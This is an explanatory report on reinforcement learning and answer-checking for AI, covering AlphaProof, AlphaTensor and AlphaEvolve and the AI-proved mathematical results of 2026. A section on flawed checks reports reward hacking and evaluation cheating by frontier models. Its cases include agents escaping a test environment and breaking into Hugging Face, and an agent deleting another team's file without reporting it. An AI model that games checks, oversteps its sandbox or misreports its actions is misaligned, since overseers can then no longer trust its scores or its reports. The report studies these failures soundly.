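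Only guesses are available for how the largest developers divide their compute between pre-training and RL. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but not quite there. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the major gains were coming from increases in RL compute. None of the three companies appears to have published its split, and Meta's chart for Muse Spark shows the number of training steps but not the compute used per step. Outsiders therefore cannot plot the leading models on a curve like the one in Khatri and colleagues' study, or tell how close those models are to a ceiling.

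### The supply of problems

More training compute helps only if there are suitable problems to train on. A problem the model solves 99% of the time carries as little information per attempt as one it solves 1% of the time. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of attempts, and this raised the model's performance ceiling. As a model improves, it therefore uses up its supply of useful problems, much as pretraining uses up the supply of text.

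Companies are spending heavily on new RL tasks. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed paying more than $1 billion over the following year for RL environments, the tasks and simulated workplaces in which models practise. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL. The leading companies have not made public how many tasks they have, or how many are still hard enough for their models to learn from.

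Software can produce some of these tasks. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that the model was solving most of its problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version. In one kind, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild the feature so that the program's original tests pass. This method provides a new problem and a way to check the answer, but it works only where somebody has already written a working program with good tests.

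## What checks the answers, and what happens without a reliable check

A training problem is useful only if there is a way to check the answers. An answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved, so going beyond what people have solved requires a way to check an answer without knowing the correct one in advance.

Such checks are possible because confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but even someone who could never have solved it can check the finished grid in a minute or two. RL can in principle take a system past everyone who taught it when a check like this exists, but otherwise the system can learn only as much as its judges can recognise.

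### From proofs to opinions

Suppose a model writes a program that plans routes for delivery vans. The strongest check would be a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, that the program never overloads a van. If a proof checker accepts every step, the claim holds for every possible set of parcels. The main remaining risk is that the formal claim differs from what people meant. For example, it might limit the number of parcels in a van instead of their weight.

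A test suite is a weaker check. It might run the program on 50 past days and check that every parcel arrived on time, but a program can pass all 50 tests and fail on the next day's parcels. A model can also pass by finding information it should not have had, such as a file with the expected routes. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination and found cases of it in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks.

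A simulator could send vans through simulated traffic and score each route for time and fuel. The score is detailed enough for the model to improve gradually, but it describes only the simulated city. If the simulated vans can turn around instantly, training will favour routes full of U-turns.

A learned judge is a neural network that predicts how an expert would rate the plan. It can assess things that no program can measure, such as whether the drivers will find the instructions clear, but it makes mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Learned judges can still be good enough for difficult work. *MaxProof*, a paper from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes training a judge of mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. With this system, the company's M3 model scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical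 Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 US olympiad. Olympiad proofs suit this approach because experts largely agree on how to mark them, and developers can compare the judge's marks with the experts' marks.

The last resort is a person's opinion. A dispatcher who reads the plan may notice a problem that every automatic check missed, but may also reject a good plan because it looks odd.

The strongest checks cover the fewest tasks. A proof can guarantee that no van is overloaded, but not that customers will be happy with the service.

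### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton used as an example of learning from experience, had the strongest kind of check. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero that learns to find proofs in Lean.

AlphaProof first needed problems to practise on, but people had written few in Lean, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the number of original problems as about a million. A mistranslation probably did little harm at this stage. If the translator dropped a condition and made a true statement false, AlphaProof could still practise by disproving it.

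AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. Its language model proposes steps, such as using induction, and a tree search explores where they lead, as AlphaZero's search did with moves. But a step in a proof can split the task. Induction, for example, requires proving both the first case and that each case implies the next. The search therefore judges such a step by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser.

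Whenever Lean accepts a proof or disproof, training makes the language model more likely to produce similar steps. The system doesn't need a human proof of the statement, so it could also learn from problems nobody has solved.

On a very hard problem, however, every attempt may fail and leave nothing to learn from. AlphaProof deals with this by generating variants of the problem and practising on them. Rute (2024), in an online discussion among Lean users, relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. If a problem concerns all numbers of some kind, AlphaProof might first try to prove the statement for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. Some of these variants are easy enough to prove, and each success changes the network a little before it returns to the original problem. Hubert and colleagues call the method Test-Time RL and report that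 it uses millions of variants for the hardest problems.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of 609 contestants reached. The programs had easier conditions than the contestants, because people translated the problems into Lean for them and they took up to three days on some problems, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The problems had known solutions, so AlphaProof did not add to mathematical knowledge. Its method matters because nothing in the training loop depended on anyone knowing a proof.

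### Two ways to multiply matrices

DeepMind did produce new knowledge with two other systems, both of which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Only one of them learned to solve the problem by RL.

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the entries of the two matrices are $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$, two of Strassen's seven products add up to the top-right entry of the answer:

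$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})+(a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22}=a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$$

Both sides use two multiplications. The saving comes from reusing each of the two products on the left in another entry of the answer.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with $R$ multiplications can multiply larger $N\times N$ matrices with about $N^{\log_4 R}$ multiplications. Reducing $R$ from 49 to 48 cuts the total by about 12% for matrices with 4,096 rows, because the saving compounds over six rounds of splitting.

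A better method is very hard to find but easy to check. A computer expands the products, as in the equation above, and compares the two sides. The check is exact and does not require knowing the best possible method.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game for one player. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, written $T_n$, which records which entries the computer has to multiply and where each product belongs. For 4×4 matrices it measures 16 × 16 × 16. Each move chooses three lists of numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, which together describe one multiplication, and subtracts the corresponding pattern from the table. If the table contains only zeros after $R$ moves, then

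$$T_n=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u^{(r)}\otimes v^{(r)}\otimes w^{(r)}$$

and the moves form a correct method with $R$ multiplications. The symbol $\otimes$ means combining the three lists into a table by multiplying every choice of one number from each.

The player loses one point per move, so a method with 47 multiplications scores −47, better than Strassen's −49. If the player runs out of moves, it loses more points based on an upper estimate of how many moves the remaining table would need, so attempts that come close get partial credit.

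The player, AlphaTensor, learned the game with a network and a tree search based on AlphaZero's. A typical position allows more than 10<sup>12</sup> moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the search considers only a sample of them. AlphaTensor also learned by imitating examples that no person had to solve. Fawzi and colleagues made each example by picking random moves and adding up their patterns, which gave a table whose solution they already knew. Training on both the examples and the game worked substantially better than training on either alone.

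AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 multiplications to 76. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that matched the existing count of 49 multiplications, but none that used fewer.

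AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's second system, changes programs instead of training a network. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop in which Gemini models receive some of the best programs so far and propose changes. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones go into later rounds. For matrix multiplication, the programs were themselves search procedures, and AlphaEvolve improved one through 15 changes until it found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which builds on the same approach, notes that AlphaEvolve does no training on the problem it is solving, so the Gemini models' weights stay the same.

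Mathematicians soon improved on this result. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only rational numbers. They note that another group had already announced a similar result. Nobody knows whether 48 multiplications is the minimum. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives 34 as the best proven lower bound.

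AlphaTensor could not have found AlphaEvolve's original method, because it did not work with complex numbers and could use only coefficients from a short list. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method also remains the better result in arithmetic modulo 2, where the method of Dumas and colleagues does not work. So the results do not show that AlphaEvolve is better at searching. They do show that a capable model with a good checker can improve on decades of human work without any RL on the problem, although Google had very probably used RL earlier to train the Gemini models. A new result from an AI system is therefore not in itself evidence for what RL can do.

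RL trains the model, whereas search can find better answers without changing it. AlphaTensor's network learned from all matrix sizes together, and Fawzi and colleagues report that strategies from one size helped with others. AlphaEvolve finds better programs, but the Gemini models it uses don't get better at the next problem.

AlphaEvolve's success also depends on the people who use it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied it to 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. On one problem about inequalities, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars. But AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert wrote the instructions. On one geometric problem, it stopped well short of the best known construction.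 When the researchers told it how good a construction was possible, without explaining how to build one, it immediately did much better and eventually matched the best known size, but nobody can give that hint for a problem whose best answer is unknown.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems where progress needs a deep new insight.

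Their work also shows the limits of formal checking. One problem asks for the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, another AI system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and AlphaProof could not translate it, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. At the time, AlphaProof could translate only simple proofs whose steps were already in Lean's library. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 go far beyond that limit.

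### How a flawed check misleads training

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the check instead of doing the task. It becomes more likely as optimisation pressure grows, meaning that more training, attempts or skill go into raising the score.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, and the check wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted attempts that are really correct is

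$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)f}$$

If the check wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect attempts, the share depends on how hard the problem is:

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

On easy problems, almost every reward goes to a correct solution, so the flaw does little harm. On a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, ten out of eleven rewards go to mistakes. Training then mostly reinforces whatever got those mistakes past the check, which raises $f$ and makes the next round worse. The flaw therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, which a system must learn from to go beyond people. The experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* suggest a further difficulty, since a trick that worked on many problems was easier for the network to learn than the correct answers were.

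A system can exploit a flawed check without any training. If a search makes 1,000 incorrect attempts and the check has a 1% chance of accepting each one, it will almost certainly accept at least one. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit flawed checks, although its models' weights never changed. For instance, some problems require a function that is never negative, but an evaluator can test it at only a limited number of points, so a search can find a function that dips below zero between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited the mistakes of cheap language models used in the evaluation. With an exact check, $f$ is zero and more pressure does no harm, if people have stated the problem correctly.

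More capable models can also find flaws that weaker ones would miss, so NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat to tests of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The most serious known case happened in July 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

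Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models on 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test counts three kinds of behavior as cheating, which are tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

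OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training a capable agent therefore does not have to produce frequent cheating. But the companies do not publish how much RL each model had or how good the checks were, so we can't tell from these figures whether more training led to more cheating. A low rate in 25 scenarios is also weak evidence of what a model would do in an unfamiliar one.

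Cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. InternetUA describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. According to *Forbes Australia*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, warned in a November 2026 talk in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He attributed the risk to training that rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people.

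### Work that no program can mark

Most work has no proof checker or test suite. RL might still make a model better at that work if the skills it learns on checkable problems carry over.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several ways. Each run used 5,000 prompts, which were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model was never given the correct answers.

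| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | Programming | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The last column shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response, with an adjustment for length.

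Training on checked mathematics improved open-ended chat, but much less than training on chat requests did. More checkable problems did not help. Another model, trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on open-ended chat. Training on chat requests, by contrast, improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on checked mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems.

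The gain in mathematics scores is remarkable because the reward had no access to correct answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning from people's preferences. The result also fits the evidence that short RL runs on small models mostly bring out abilities the models already have, since several different rewards can do that. It is weak evidence about whether long training against a proof checker would improve a large model's essays.

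The chat scores also need some caution, because a model trained to score well with one network may simply have learned what such networks reward. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the ranking stayed the same, but the score after chat training fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the score after training on mathematics with checked answers fell from 29.9% to 8.9%.

If nobody can check an answer directly, a reader might hope to judge it by the reasoning that led to it. But Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that rewarding correct answers does not reliably produce reasoning that serves this purpose. Their first measure is how much the written reasoning affects the model's answer. They cut the reasoning short after each token, force the model to answer, and compare the probability of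 its final answer at that point, $p_k$, with the probability after all $T$ tokens, $p_T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If a model assigns 90% probability to its answer before it writes any reasoning, and the probability stays at 90% throughout, the measure is zero.

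The second measure is whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another language model, once with the original question and once without it. If the model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by RL on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but the reasoning's influence on the answer fell in 19 of the 40, and its sufficiency fell in 17. In 18 kinds, the reasoning ended up with almost no influence on the answer, and the model usually did about as well on these when it was trained to answer without writing any reasoning. The reasoning became reliably more useful only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, probably because the model could not solve those puzzles without it.

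The problem can be fixed, at least in small models. A little supervised fine-tuning on good worked examples before RL made the reasoning much more useful. Adding a reward for the two measures also worked, and it kept the gains in accuracy without needing worked examples. As with the delivery vans, training improved what the check measured. An answer key does not measure the quality of the explanation, so developers who want good explanations have to reward them too.

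An answer key can't test whether a model has noticed the most important result in a pile of data, so ordinary RL with checked answers gives the model little practice at this. An AI judge could score such work, but language models tend to prefer their own output. If a model with this bias marked its own attempts during training, it could reward the faults it should learn to avoid.

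## The mathematics AI proved in 2026 and what it shows

Mathematics has the most reliable checks, and in 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important. AI has therefore produced knowledge that nobody had. It is much harder to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the companies combined it with several other things and have published little about their training.

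### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The year began with modest problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind thousands of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted a chatbot's solution to one of them on Christmas morning 2025. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. By January 4 they had solved a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 of the problems. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more that were still listed as open.

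The unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model settled in May, was not one of these. It asks how to place $n$ points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. Points spaced an inch apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$. If the grid spacing is a fifth of an inch instead, each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly an inch away, because going five steps in one direction covers the same distance as going three steps across and four up. That gives about $6n$ pairs. With still finer grids the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but extremely slowly, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that its model had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The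 mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014, which is enough to give more pairs than any grid when $n$ is large.

Over the summer, Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry that had been open for 87 years, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model, all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

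In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. Its agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

On October 6 OpenAI released papers on hundreds of problems. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture. This implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Another paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

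The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula predicts roughly how many primes lie below a number $x$, and the size of its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2, which would keep the error to roughly $\sqrt{x}$. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from thin regions at the edges of the strip, which narrow with distance from the real axis. That month OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the error is at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. There are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes below 10<sup>80</sup>. The October result limits the error in that count to around 10<sup>70</sup>,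 and the full hypothesis would limit it to around 10<sup>40</sup>.

Anthropic had already reported that an unreleased version of Claude, when asked to prove the full hypothesis, failed but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had made with Claude.

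Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. A computer can calculate the determinant of a 100-by-100 table in under a million steps. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent is not bounded by any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity, at least "for now", in a November blog post titled *VP ≠ VNP*.

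### Success rates and costs

The October release gives the best figures on how often these systems succeed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, or 9%. (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) counts 377 results.) OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted, and reports special cases for another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most were general proofs, which a search for a single example could not have produced.

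A complete Lean proof came with 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

| Work | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| DeepMind, 9 of 353 Erdős problems (May) | a few hundred dollars per problem |
| OpenAI, ten results (August) | about $2,000 in total |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes (September) | 130 billion tokens, or about $6.5 million at public prices |
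| OpenAI, October release | roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |

The August figure is the price of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) reads it as $2,000 for each problem, which would still be cheap. The Navier–Stokes estimate uses a price that Willison applied to the whole September effort on several problems. It fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The October range is a very rough guess by Leech and colleagues, based on an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

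Most of these figures leave out failed attempts. If every problem in the October release took as much computing as a solved one, each result cost nearly 11 times as much, or about $1,100 to $11,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company also tried other major problems in August without success, though it did not spend much on any of them. Even several thousand dollars is very little for a question that specialists had worked on for decades.

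### Old ideas and new constructions

The quasi-Riemann proof surprised number theorists because it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who helped pioneer some of the techniques it uses, told Quanta Magazine that it is "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had proved the result would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

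The Unique Games proof seems to be more original. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse*, an October 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If other specialists agree, these systems did more than recombine known methods.

Several of the August results look more like Dunn's description. One is a theorem about games played with quantum devices, and Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of it in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the AI proof starts where his 2016 paper left off and gets past that paper's limitations with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. But Yuen also describes a leap of intuition, at the centre of the argument, that OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning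 does not explain.

Another August result, a new lower limit on the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent, drew more criticism. In the comments on Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, two readers argued that it only applies classical techniques, and one of them complained of learning nothing new from it about proving such limits. Aaronson asked why, in that case, nobody had improved the limit on such a famous problem for decades. One reader replied that the best-known research programme on the permanent was about a different measure of difficulty. The other thought the proof was unlikely to lead towards VP ≠ VNP, because the same method works for quantities that are easy to calculate. Less than four months later, AI systems had also proved VP ≠ VNP.

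The unit distance result falls somewhere in between. Erdős's grids can be described with the Gaussian integers, which treat the grid point (3, 4) as the single number $3+4i$. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but did not expect them to matter for a problem about points in a plane. The number theorist Arul Shankar told OpenAI that the paper shows AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom asked whether the result had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes".

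A proof can be a synthesis of known methods without being routine. If mathematicians have 10,000 techniques, there are about 50 million ways to choose two of them and 167 billion ways to choose three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, and Dunn and other experts who knew the ingredients of the quasi-Riemann proof had not found the one that worked. Much human mathematics also consists of finding new uses for old methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common remark that each mathematician has only a few tricks. OpenAI's solutions to two problems use one of Sauer's own tricks, which replaces a geometric shape with a different kind of object. Sauer says the two problems could not be further apart and calls the solutions "deeply creative".

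It is less clear whether AI can build a new theory, a body of concepts that opens up many problems at once. An OpenAI researcher said that AI did not yet seem able to do this in *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, a company podcast recorded soon after the unit distance result. The Riemann proof could change that judgement, but specialists first have to understand how it works. Early readers have found that it draws on a very large part of modern number theory, which is consistent with either a vast synthesis or a new theory built on old ones.

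### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. He had tried a version that Claude wrote in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop.'"

The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had examined carefully. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written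 in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

Few papers by human mathematicians have ever been checked so thoroughly. The day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported hearing from several people who had used AI models to find problems in the draft (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People could read Masullo's argument, but it appears to have gaps, whereas there is no reasonable doubt that Alpöge's works, even though nobody can read it in full.

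Whether the Riemann proof belongs to human knowledge depends on what we mean by knowing. People often know things they could not work out themselves. Someone who multiplies two twelve-digit numbers on a calculator knows the product because the calculator is reliable. In this sense, people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They can also use the result, because mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption.

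But nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis is true, and most mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for that explanation. Yuen could read the quantum proof in an afternoon but makes the same complaint about it. Neither checking every calculation nor having a Lean certificate would explain why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from November by how well people understand them. The best understood is a readable proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu about fluids without viscosity. The second is a proof about fluids with viscosity and no outside force, which follows a strategy experts can recognise but still needs a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes last,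 and Tao expects it to take some time to understand, though Alpöge can help others.

Mathematicians have digested some of the other results. Within weeks of the unit distance announcement, they had improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. Number theorists have also worked through much of the quasi-Riemann proof. These ideas have become part of human knowledge in the fuller sense, as AlphaZero's chess ideas did to a small extent when grandmasters studied its moves.

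AI proofs may not always lead to further advances. In a post on September 3, before anyone had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers already simulate fluids well without one. The problem's value lay largely in the methods people would develop while solving it, and Tao feared that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics itself is about to be "solved", as people often say of chess and Go. The comparison is only partly right, because a winning move in Go wins even if nobody understands it, whereas a proof can also provide methods for the next problem.

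A readable paper that accompanies a Lean proof may not explain the argument that Lean checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds, but someone who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning

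Several things besides RL could explain these results. Pretraining exposed the models to much of the mathematical literature. The companies also used a lot of test-time compute and sometimes ran thousands of agents together, and people chose the problems and guided the work.

Pretraining very probably supplied many of the ingredients. Number theorists recognise the methods in the quasi-Riemann proof, as Yuen and Sauer recognise their own. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that the models learned to reason by copying arguments that mathematicians had made freely available. Some ingredients could also have come from web searches during the work. The unit distance model could look things up, and the Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But Alpöge had Fable solve five of OpenAI's ten August problems within a day without internet access,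 so in those cases it had to work from what it had learned in training. OpenAI's announcements of these results do not list the mathematical texts its models trained on.

OpenAI reports that its unit distance model's success rate rose to almost 50% when researchers gave it more test-time compute, meaning more time to think, so the model's proof was not just luck. But computing time alone is not enough to produce good reasoning. Alex Wei, one of the researchers, recalls on the podcast that he once tried using more compute on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and got nothing interesting. That model was also much weaker to begin with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

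Only some of the results depended on large teams of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve the Euler problem, a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Leech and colleagues argue that most results in the October release could not have used teams that large, because each took only three hours of ChatGPT Pro. They add that the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

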